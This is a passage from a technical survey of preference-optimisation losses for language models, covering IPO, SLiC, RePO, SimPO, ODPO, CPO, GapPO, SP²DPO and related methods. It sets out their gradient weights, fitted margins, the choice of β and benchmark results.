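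In Azar and colleagues' table, the winning response took all the probability, but prolonged training of a neural network can shift some of it to responses that nobody rated. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible responses, using a simulated annotator that always preferred the one correct response. Two of the ten responses never appeared in the data. The probability of the correct responses rose at first, but over 500 passes it fell again and the probability of the two unseen responses rose.

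### IPO's linear weight

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to RLHF's objective. Let q be the probability that raters prefer a response to some alternative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximising reward amounts to maximising the average log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which have no upper limit. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. IPO instead maximises the average of q, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ.

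The optimal policy has the same form as in RLHF, with an average preference probability in place of the reward. Write q̄(y) for the probability that raters prefer y to a response drawn at random from the source of the data. The optimum then satisfies

ρ = [ q̄(y_w) − q̄(y_l) ] / τ

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so ρ can never exceed 1/τ. Nobody observes q̄, but the recorded labels can take its place in a regression. Each pair enters twice. With the chosen response first, the target for the log-ratio difference is 1/τ, and with the rejected response first it is 0. The average squared error is

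½ [ (ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ² ] = ( ρ − 1/(2τ) )² + constant

Azar and colleagues prove that using labels in this way leaves the optimum unchanged if both responses are independent samples from the same distribution. Setting β = 2τ turns the loss into (u − 1)², apart from a constant factor, and the weight is

g(u) = 2(1 − u)

This is a straight line that crosses zero at u = 1. Above that point the weight is negative, which reverses the step. Training on a pair with a margin of 2 makes the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely, until the margin is back at 1. The constant β now sets the same target, ρ = 1/β, for every pair. With β = 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e^10, or about 22,000.

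When raters disagree, the fitted margin solves p(1 − u) = (1 − p)(1 + u), which gives

u = 2p − 1

This is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response minus the share who prefer the rejected one. It is 0.5 when 75% prefer the chosen response and 1 only when all of them do.

In the three-response example, the margins cannot all equal 1, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The IPO loss is smallest when a leads b and b leads c by 2/3 each, so that a leads c by 4/3. The comparison between a and c then has a weight of −2/3, the other two have weights of 2/3, and the pushes on each response cancel. The probability of a is then 0.36 for β = 10, 0.56 for β = 1 and 0.999 for β = 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, as Azar and colleagues also found when they trained policies with IPO.

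The drawback of IPO's linear weight is that it grows without limit on badly misranked pairs. A pair at margin −4 counts five times as much as a new pair, compared with about twice as much under DPO, and a pair at −9 counts ten times as much. If the labels are right, this more strongly corrects the pairs that DPO tends to leave misranked. If a label is wrong, that one pair can outweigh several correctly labelled ones. Very well-fitted pairs can also distort training, since the loss lowers the margin of a pair at 6 as strongly as it raises the margin of a pair at −4. The truncated squared loss removes this downward pull but keeps the large weights on misranked pairs.

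### SLiC's on-off weight

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, max(0, 1 − u). The loss falls linearly until u = 1 and is 0 from there on, so a pair's weight is 1 below u = 1 and 0 above it. A pair at margin −4 gets the same weight as a new pair. A pair that has passed the threshold stops contributing to the gradient unless updates from other pairs move it back below the threshold.

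The fitted margin is 1 for any p between one half and 1. While u is between −1 and 1, labels on both sides have a weight of 1, so the net upward push is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Above 1, the labels that favour the response have no weight, but the dissenting labels still push the margin down, so it settles at 1. A majority of 51% reaches the same margin as a majority of 99%, but much more slowly. If the raters are unanimous, every margin of 1 or more gives zero loss, and training on the pair stops soon after its margin crosses 1.

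This loss differs from the original one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained with

max( 0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − λ log π_θ(y_t|x)

The SLiC hinge compares raw log-probabilities without a reference model, and the SLiC experiments use δ = 1. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a target text y_t. It keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring a second model in memory.

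Zhao and colleagues applied this loss to human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries. According to a ranking model, their starting model beat human-written summaries 45% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised this to 52%, and SLiC raised it to 83%. But the summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so Zhao and colleagues had to pick a checkpoint from before the summaries became too long.

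*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the raw log-probabilities with log-ratios to a reference model, which gives the hinge loss in u. It also dropped the fine-tuning term, which had made little difference. The two versions switch off at different points. For the earlier pair with reference log-probabilities of −120 (chosen) and −100 (rejected), the original loss keeps its weight at 1 until the chosen response is ahead by 1, which requires ρ = 21. The reference-based loss with β = 0.1 switches off at ρ = 10, when the chosen response is still 10 behind. If the reference log-probabilities are swapped, the original loss gives the pair no weight, while the reference-based loss stays active until ρ reaches 10.

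On the Reddit data, a language model compared the summaries from Liu and colleagues' model with the target summaries. Their model won 66.6% of comparisons when the hinge used log-ratios to the reference model and 60.5% when it used raw log-probabilities. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figures were 22.9% and 15.7%. DPO was only about one point ahead of the log-ratio hinge on each dataset, so in these experiments using the reference model mattered more than the shape of the weight.

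### Regularisation and the choice of β

Every pair starts at u = 0, so early training depends on the shape of f near that point. Tang and colleagues use the second-order expansion

f(u) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) u + ½ f″(0) u²

The linear term favours a larger margin. If f″(0) is positive, the quadratic term penalises any movement of ρ away from 0, its value under the reference model. Completing the square shows that minimising this approximation is the same as minimising

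(β′ρ − 1)², with β′ = β f″(0) / |f′(0)|

A smooth, locally convex loss in this family therefore initially behaves like IPO with an adjusted β. For DPO, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so β′ = β/2, and DPO with β = 0.2 starts out like IPO with β = 0.1. DPO's fitted margin is likewise about twice IPO's when p is close to one half, but the ratio grows to 2.2 at p = 0.75 and 4.7 at p = 0.99, where the approximation no longer holds. The hinge loss has no curvature at 0, so it does not limit the margin's growth before the threshold.

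The tail of f determines how each loss treats pairs with large margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage weights shrink but stay positive, so the margin of a consistently labelled pair keeps growing. The hinge and truncated squared weights drop to zero at u = 1, and the squared loss reduces margins beyond that point. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment with all six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to response a under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses and stayed closer to the reference model under the other three.

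The same β thus allows more movement under DPO than under IPO or SLiC. Tang and colleagues advise a larger β for DPO to keep regularisation at a fixed level. In their sweep, the two squared losses did best at a lower β than most of the others.

Even with a well-chosen β, none of these losses controls the KL divergence directly. The quadratic term averages ρ² over the pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over responses that the policy produces. Tang and colleagues show that the two penalties have the same gradient when the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, the KL divergence can change while the quadratic term does not. For instance, if the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by 50, ρ and the IPO loss stay the same.

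Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied IPO on freshly sampled responses labelled by a preference model. They prove that the optimum is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response and each is penalised for its KL divergence from the reference model. Neither policy can do better at this equilibrium by changing alone. The result does not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

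### RePO: the on-off weight without a reference model

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, returned to the on-off weight with a different margin, the difference in average log-probability per token:

s = log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x) / |y_l|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The loss is max(0, m − s), so a pair has a weight of 1 while s is below the target margin m and 0 once s reaches it. RePO uses no reference model or β, so m, usually between 0 and 1, is the only constant in the loss to tune.

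The per-token margin comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO with the weight σ(β(m − s)). As β grows, this sigmoid approaches a step at s = m. Wu and colleagues present RePO as this limit. In their experiments, SimPO's performance improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and approached RePO's.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the hinge is the convex envelope of the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise. On a bounded range, and up to scale, the hinge is the largest convex function that never exceeds the 0–1 loss. They conclude that minimising the hinge also minimises the number of errors, which is true for a single pair but can fail for a dataset in which pairs conflict. One pair that falls short of the threshold by 10 adds as much to the hinge loss as ten pairs that each fall short by 1, so the policy with the lowest total loss may misrank more pairs than necessary.

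They argue on practical grounds that the on-off weight removes pairs the policy has already learned. In a run with m = 0.4, 48% of pairs had zero weight after 200 of the 467 training steps, and 58% after 400. Performance rose and then fell as they increased m. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. For the second Llama column, a stronger reward model ranked the training responses.

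| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC (original loss) | 26.9 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

RePO scores 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than SimPO. The original SLiC loss has the same step-shaped weight as RePO but scores 6 to 24 points lower. Most of that gap probably comes from their other differences, namely the division by length and the fine-tuning term. IPO does worse than DPO on three of the four models, despite its better-behaved optimum.

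Wu and colleagues also tested the step with DPO's own log-ratios. Replacing s with ρ gives max(0, m − ρ), which is the reference-based SLiC loss with β = 1/m, apart from a constant factor. Switching from DPO's loss to this one raised the win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 (with the stronger reward model) and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues had found that the same loss performed slightly worse than DPO, so the evidence does not clearly favour either shape.

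RePO++ is a hybrid that keeps the sigmoid weight for pairs below the threshold and gives pairs above it zero weight. With DPO's log-ratios, it reached 50.8% and 71.8% on two models, better than the plain step weight on one and worse on the other. The sigmoid lies between 1/2 and 1 below the threshold, so no active pair gets more than twice the weight of another.

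## SimPO and ODPO: adding a target margin

RePO's weight drops to zero as soon as a pair reaches the threshold. Another option is to keep DPO's smooth curve and slide it to the right, by subtracting a constant m, the target margin, from u inside the sigmoid. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(u − m), and its weight is

g(u) = σ(m − u)

The weight now reaches 1/2 at u = m instead of u = 0, so pairs with a positive margin keep contributing for longer.

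| Target margin m | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 2 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 8.2 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 1.4 | 3.70 |

The weight at −4 is already close to its ceiling of 1, so a target margin mainly raises the weights of pairs that the policy fits well. This reduces the badly fitted pairs' share of the total weight. As m grows, every weight approaches 1, the constant weight used in the "unlikelihood" baseline.

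When raters disagree, every label subtracts m from the margin in its own favour, so the fitted margin solves

p σ(m − u) = (1 − p) σ(m + u)

This is a quadratic equation in e^u, with the solution

e^u = [ (2p − 1)e^m + √( (2p − 1)² e^(2m) + 4p(1 − p) ) ] / ( 2(1 − p) )

For p = 0.75 and m = 1, the fitted margin is 1.78, and σ(1.78) = 0.86, so the fit no longer reproduces the true share of 0.75. A target margin exaggerates every majority: it multiplies the log-odds by (1 + e^m)/2 near p = 1/2, or 1.86 for m = 1, and adds almost exactly m to them when nearly all raters agree.

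DPO also subtracts β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] from the policy's own log-probability gap. Unlike the target margin m, this term changes sign when the label is reversed, so DPO can use any reference model and still recover the Bradley-Terry probability.

### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) combines a target margin with a new score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO trains a ratio to the reference model, although the policy generates text alone. After DPO training, almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin still had a lower average log-probability per token for the chosen response. SimPO makes this average the score. The margin is u = βs, where s is the per-token difference that RePO also uses, and the loss is

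−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − m )

No reference model is needed, which cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. The gradient for one pair is

∇ℓ = −β σ(m − βs) [ (1/|y_w|) ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

DPO adds up the gradients of all tokens in a response, so a response of 400 tokens contributes four times as many terms as one of 100. SimPO averages them within each response, which changes the direction of the step as well as the weight.

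SimPO also gives pairs different weights at the start of training, whereas DPO starts every pair at 0.5. For example, with β = 2 and m = 1, the pair could have log-probabilities of −120 (chosen) and −100 (rejected). If both responses have 100 tokens, the averages are −1.2 and −1.0, the margin is −0.4 and the weight is 0.80. If the chosen response has 150 tokens instead, its average is −0.8, the margin is 0.4 and the weight is 0.65.

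Meng and colleagues mostly used β between 2 and 2.5, compared with DPO's 0.1. Because SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability of a 200-token response by only 0.01. The required gap per token is m/β, which corresponds to RePO's threshold and ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 in their four main set-ups. A gap of 0.8 means that the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens is 2.2 times that of the rejected response's tokens.

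SimPO beat DPO in all four set-ups, by 3.8 to 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Each score has a standard deviation of roughly one point. Meng and colleagues then removed each component from SimPO and added each to DPO. In the table, "base" is a model they fine-tuned on example answers, and "instruct" is a publicly released chat model.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
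|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with m = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Length normalisation matters more to SimPO than the target margin. Without length normalisation, SimPO does worse than DPO and writes long, repetitive text. The margin adds 4.7 points on one model and 1.2 on the other, but it does not help DPO. This may be partly because, as Meng and colleagues suggest, DPO's reference model already gives each pair a target. However, the reference term favours the rejected response about as often as the chosen one, which makes it a poor substitute for a constant positive margin. Length normalisation helped DPO only on the base model, whose preference data had a strong length bias.

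As Meng and colleagues raised the target margin m, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose at first and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen responses also dropped, although the loss is meant to favour them.

SimPO can improve chat quality while making a model worse at other tasks. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a win rate of 53.7% after further training with SimPO, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate kept maths accuracy at 77.0% but lowered the win rate to 44.6%. Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO caused a similar loss in maths accuracy, so the target margin is probably not the main cause.

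### ODPO

A constant m demands the same separation from a near tie as from a pair in which one response is toxic. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead set the target from the difference in quality between the two responses. Their method, ODPO, keeps DPO's margin u = βρ and uses

m = α f( score(x, y_w) − score(x, y_l) )

where f is an increasing function, α sets its strength, and the scores come from a classifier or from human ratings. (Later schemes use the same quality gap to multiply the loss or to set β.)

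The ODPO derivation reinterprets the Bradley-Terry model as adding independent Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The difference between the two noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution centred on u. It exceeds 0 with probability σ(u), the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and exceeds m with probability σ(u − m), the likelihood that ODPO maximises.

The likelihood is the probability that the noisy difference exceeds m, so a larger margin u always fits a consistent label better, and u still has no upper limit. If the score gap were treated as an exact observation of the noisy difference, the likelihood would be the logistic density, which peaks at u = m. The weight would then be negative for u above m, as in IPO.

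In the main experiments f is the logarithm and α = 1. For a score gap k, the weight is

σ(log k − u) = k / (k + e^u)

A new pair therefore starts with a weight of k/(k + 1), which equals DPO's 1/2 when k = 1. When k < 1, the target margin is negative and the pair gets less weight than under DPO.

This matters for the first experiment, in which GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone. The scoring rule gives negative reviews at most 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their pair starts with a weight of at most 1/3. A positive and a negative review differ by 1 to 2, so their pair starts with a weight between 1/2 and 2/3. The largest target margin in the experiment is only log 2 = 0.69. ODPO's advantage on this task therefore probably comes more from giving near ties little weight than from requiring wide margins.

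Amini and colleagues varied β and compared the methods by which runs fell on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other run beat them on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, every run on the frontier used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, two thirds of them did. When they used 8,000 or 9,000 pairs to train a model to avoid toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

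The choice of f also affects how far the policy moves. The sentiment model reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the target was the log-scaled gap, but only at a divergence of about 1 when the target was the raw gap, which is never negative. Even with the raw gap, it did better than DPO.

The evidence on summarisation is weaker. Amini and colleagues took the gap from human ratings on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare the ODPO and DPO summaries of 100 posts. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%.

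### Margins that change during training

ODPO needs quality scores as well as the labels. Two successors to SimPO compute a target for each pair from the policy itself and adjust it in opposite directions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, use SimPO's score with the target

m = γ + α M*

Here γ is a constant, and M* is the pair's DPO margin βρ, standardised by subtracting the mean over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. Training treats m as a constant when computing the gradient. A pair whose margin has grown more than average since the start of training gets a higher target, so its weight falls more slowly than under SimPO.

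They motivate this by describing SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, whose log-probability gap supplies the constant γ. But a uniform distribution gives responses of equal length the same probability, so the gap is zero. Dividing by length makes it zero for responses of unequal length too. No reference model can supply the same positive constant whichever response is preferred, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses flips the sign of the gap. The description fits SimPO with m = 0, and the target margin is a separate addition.

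AlphaDPO does not reduce to DPO at α = 1 either, as Wu and colleagues suggest it does. If one leaves out the standardisation and the division by length, the policy's log-probabilities cancel and the weight becomes

σ( γ − β log[ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

This weight stays fixed throughout training and is largest for pairs that the reference model misranks. For smaller α, the policy's log-probabilities remain, but the reference term still has the opposite sign from DPO's.

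Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, regard continued training on correctly ranked pairs as overfitting, and weak gradients on misranked pairs as underfitting. A constant target, in their view, corrects only the second fault. AMaPO compares each pair's margin u with the mean μ and standard deviation σ_B of the margins in the current batch:

a = max( 0, μ(μ − u)/σ_B )

The target is 0 if a = 0 and βe^a otherwise. With β = 3, μ = 1 and σ_B = 2, the weights at the four test margins are 1.000, 0.993, 0.119 and 0.002. Pairs above the batch mean get DPO's weight, and pairs below it get nearly the full weight. The weight drops from 0.88 just below the mean to 0.27 just above it. The formula also depends on μ being positive. If most of a batch is misranked and μ is negative, the pairs above the mean receive the extra target and those below it get none.

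On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell better responses from worse ones, AMaPO's accuracy was 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SimPO's. AlphaDPO came within 1.5 points of AMaPO on all four models and beat it on one. The two methods use opposing rules but reached similar accuracy, so it is hard to accept either explanation.

The ablations are also mixed. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, removing any component of AMaPO lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. AMaPO's zero target for correctly ranked pairs is meant to counter overfitting, but on the instruct version, giving those pairs a nonzero target raised the score from 46.1% to 48.6%.

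### ξ-DPO: choosing the target from the data

SimPO's β and m interact because β sets both the steepness of the weight and the gap per token that m requires, which is m/β. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right values depend on how far apart the responses in a dataset are. In its experiments, Pythia 2.8B was trained with SimPO. On pairs that were close together, the win rate rose from 3% to 49% as m fell from 6 to 1. On pairs that were far apart, it stayed between 30% and 31%. But the experiments used β = 2 for the close pairs and β = 10 for the distant ones, so the required gap per token fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first case and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. An average gap of 3 means a 20-fold difference in probability per token, which could wreck a model on any dataset.

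Their replacement removes β. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token. The margin is a ratio between −1 and 1,

q = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

and the loss is the square of ξ − q when q is below the target ξ. Above it, a LeakyReLU function shrinks ξ − q towards zero before squaring. The weight is therefore IPO's straight line below the target and close to zero beyond it. The denominator counts as a constant in the gradient, so it also acts as an outside multiplier, and pairs with more probable responses take larger steps.

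Averages of −0.8 and −1.0 differ by 0.2, as do averages of −0.1 and −0.3, but q is 0.11 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. With a target of 0.35, the first pair still contributes to training, while the second contributes almost nothing.

Fan and colleagues set ξ from the distribution of q before training. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the data and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. This gave targets from 0.28 to 0.9 on four datasets. They present the squared loss as equivalent to SimPO's, but the two losses fit different margins. If 75% of raters prefer one response, the squared loss fits q to half of ξ.

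Their ablation on Llama 3 8B shows how the shape of the weight affects the win rate, which was 57.5% with LeakyReLU and 57.2% with a weight of zero above the target. With the full square, which pulls well-separated pairs back towards ξ, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%.

The next table gives length-controlled win rates for the three successors to SimPO. The figures for AMaPO and its competitors come from Deng and colleagues, and those for ξ-DPO and its competitors come from Fan and colleagues. The two groups' scores for SimPO on the same models differ by up to two points.

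| Model | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.5 | 17.2 | 24.3 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 44.7 | 46.6 | 46.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 43.8 | 46.6 | – | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 30.2 | 32.3 | – | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct, stronger reward model | 55.6 | 58.7 | – | 57.5 |
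| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 72.4 | 73.4 | – | 75.4 |

On instruct models, the three successors score within 2 points of one another and usually 1 to 3 points above SimPO. The differences are larger on base models, where AlphaDPO scores below SimPO.

### A target margin from the reference model

Yang and colleagues arrive at a target margin by trying to enforce their condition for the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, that the RLHF optimum must favour the chosen response. With c again as the reference model's log-probability preference for the rejected response and Δr as the true difference in reward, the condition for each pair is

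c < Δr/β

The proof that the two objectives differ when the condition fails starts from the RLHF optimum, slightly raises the margin of one pair that violates the condition, and shows that the DPO loss falls. However, the loss would fall for any pair whose labels all agree, whether or not the condition holds. The proof therefore restates IPO's objection about unanimous labels and does not establish a special role for the condition.

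The concern that the rejected response may stay more likely is still valid in practice. On preference data for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition at β = 0.1. The exact figure depends on a doubtful reward scale, though. Their average Δr/β was 0.20, so Δr averaged 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap that small would mean that raters pick the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. If Δr were 1 for every pair and the reference gaps were normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would violate the condition.

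Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective: γ times the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses. Differentiating the new objective gives, for a prompt with one pair,

Δr = u − γ [ 1/π*(y_w|x) + 1/π*(y_l|x) ]

where π* is the new optimum. Yang and colleagues replace π* with the reference model in the bracket, so that the target stays fixed during training. The loss is −log σ(u − m) with

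m = γ [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Taken literally, this target is extremely large. A log-probability of −120 makes 1/π_ref about 10^52, so with γ = 0.25 every pair would again have a constant weight of 1 at any margin the policy could reach. The experiments presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token, which would give targets of ordinary size.

CPO's guarantee that the chosen response ends up more likely also needs a larger target margin m than the theory states. Suppose β = 0.1, c = 20 and Δr = 1. By CPO's formula, any m above 1 is enough. But 27% of raters prefer the other response, and the loss subtracts m for their labels too. With m = 1, the fitted margin is therefore 1.65 instead of 2, which leaves the chosen response 3.5 behind in log-probability. To close that gap, m would have to exceed 1.41.

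In the main comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder queries, they scored 32.6%, 30.0% and 28.9% respectively. The AlpacaEval gap is within the noise, and the 90% intervals of CPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard overlap.

A test with damaged reference models gives stronger support. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A target margin therefore seems most useful when the reference model is poor, which is also when DPO's weight on a pair shrinks long before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

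They also tried replacing the reference model's log-probability gap with zero wherever it favours the rejected response, which is HyPO's change without its added constant. This scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with an undamaged reference and the same judge. A second proposal, E-CPOC, which Yang and colleagues did not test, imposes a minimum gap between the two log-probabilities as a hard constraint. In its sharpest form, it replaces the reference gap with the larger of that gap and a positive constant, so it amounts to HyPO with a higher floor.

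## GapPO and SP²DPO: using the size of the quality gap

A preference label shows which response won, but not by how much. Since most datasets have only one label per pair, a narrow win looks the same as a decisive one.

The size of the quality gap is often available, because many datasets derive their preference labels from scores. In UltraFeedback, a language model scored four responses to each prompt. The commonly used version pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three, so the gap varies widely between pairs. ODPO turns such a gap into a target margin, GapPO multiplies the loss by the gap, and SP²DPO gives each pair its own β.

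### GapPO: multiplying the loss

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GapPO*, weight each pair by |δ|, the absolute difference between the two scores. Applied to the DPO loss, this gives

ℓ = −|δ| log σ(u)

∇ℓ = −β |δ| σ(−u) d

Their example contrasts a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 with a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9. They object that existing methods give both pairs the same gradient weight. DPO does so only when the pairs' margins are equal, as they are at the start of training.

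| Scores | Gap | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 6 | Fitted margin, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (DPO) | – | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 4.8 and 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.54 | 1.80 | 0.429 | 0.009 | 1.10 |
| 3.2 and 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.0007 | 1.10 |

At equal margins, the clear win gets 12 times the weight of the near tie. The clear win also outweighs a near tie that is new to the policy, until the clear win's margin reaches 3.1. Some pairs in UltraFeedback have equal scores, and these get zero weight.

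The fitted margin stays the same because the multiplier appears on both sides of the balance:

p |δ| σ(−u) = (1 − p) |δ| σ(u)

An outside multiplier therefore changes how fast a pair approaches its fitted margin, and which pair has more influence when two pairs pull the shared parameters in opposite directions. It doesn't change the fitted margin itself if labels preferring either response get the same multiplier. If each rater's own scores set the multiplier, it no longer cancels. For example, if three raters prefer response A by 2 points and a fourth prefers B by 1 point, weighting the labels by these gaps moves the fitted margin from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln 6 = 1.79.

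When all labels agree, a pair's multiplier affects only how fast its margin grows, and the effect is modest. The DPO weight decays exponentially as the margin grows, so after long training a pair with 12 times the multiplier of another has a margin only about ln 12, or 2.5, larger.

Chang and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 2 and 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They report that GapPO consistently beat SimPO, IPO and two other methods at ranking pairs, and that the model's implicit rewards correlated better with the annotation scores. Both measures favour GapPO because they test agreement with the kind of score that sets its weights. A model can also rank pairs more accurately without writing better answers. *Omni-DPO* (2025) weights pairs by both their quality and the model's progress on each pair.

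### SP²DPO: a separate β for each pair

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, asked three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to judge the gap in each UltraFeedback pair. Each judge names the main kind of difference, which can be safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style. It also gives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the size of the gap and one for its confidence that the gap is real and the label correct. Every judge does this three times with differently worded instructions, and the median product of size and confidence sets that judge's β:

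β = 0.03 + 0.27 × (size × confidence)

The pair's β is the average over the three judges. The category is there for auditing and does not enter the formula.

One prompt in the dataset asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen response warns against the idea, while the rejected one suggests national parks and zoos. The pair gets β = 0.257. Another prompt asks for a picture of a dog, and both responses explain that they cannot show one and recommend an image search. This pair gets β = 0.059.

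The final dataset has 59,960 pairs, so the nine judgements per pair required about 540,000 calls to the judges. Training then costs no more than ordinary DPO, because each β stays fixed. The gradient for pair i is

∇ℓ_i = −β_i σ(−β_i ρ_i) d_i

In ordinary DPO, the β in front of the gradient hardly matters because all pairs share it. Here each pair has its own β_i, which multiplies that pair's gradient but also appears inside the sigmoid.

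He and colleagues prove that outside multipliers cannot reproduce this effect. With a common β̄ and a fixed multiplier w_i, the coefficients on d_i would have to match at every value that ρ takes during training:

β_i σ(−β_i ρ) = w_i β̄ σ(−β̄ρ)

At ρ = 0 both sigmoids equal 1/2, so w_i = β_i/β̄. At any other ρ, the equation then requires σ(−β_i ρ) = σ(−β̄ρ), so β_i = β̄. The published proof uses three nonzero values of ρ instead of starting from zero. It assumes that three pairs have different margins, but it needs a single pair's margin to change during training. It also needs the directions d_i to be linearly independent, because otherwise different coefficients could give the same total gradient. Neither point undermines the conclusion for a large network.

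### What a larger β does

The next table gives the whole coefficient, βσ(−βρ), at the values of ρ that correspond to the four test margins when β = 0.1.

| β | ρ = −40 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 20 | ρ = 60 | Fitted ρ, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.0106 | 0.0043 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.050 | 0.0119 | 0.0002 | 11.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.0007 | 0.000000005 | 3.66 |

At the start of training, when ρ = 0, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient weight of a pair with β = 0.03. Once ρ exceeds 10.4 for both pairs, the pair with β = 0.3 has the smaller weight.

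The last column follows from the fitted margin. The pushes balance at u = ln 3 for every β. Since u = βρ, the log-ratio difference ρ settles at ln 3/β. With β = 0.3, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 39. With β = 0.03, it multiplies them by about 8 × 10^15. A larger β therefore makes the first steps bigger but leaves the trained policy closer to the reference model.

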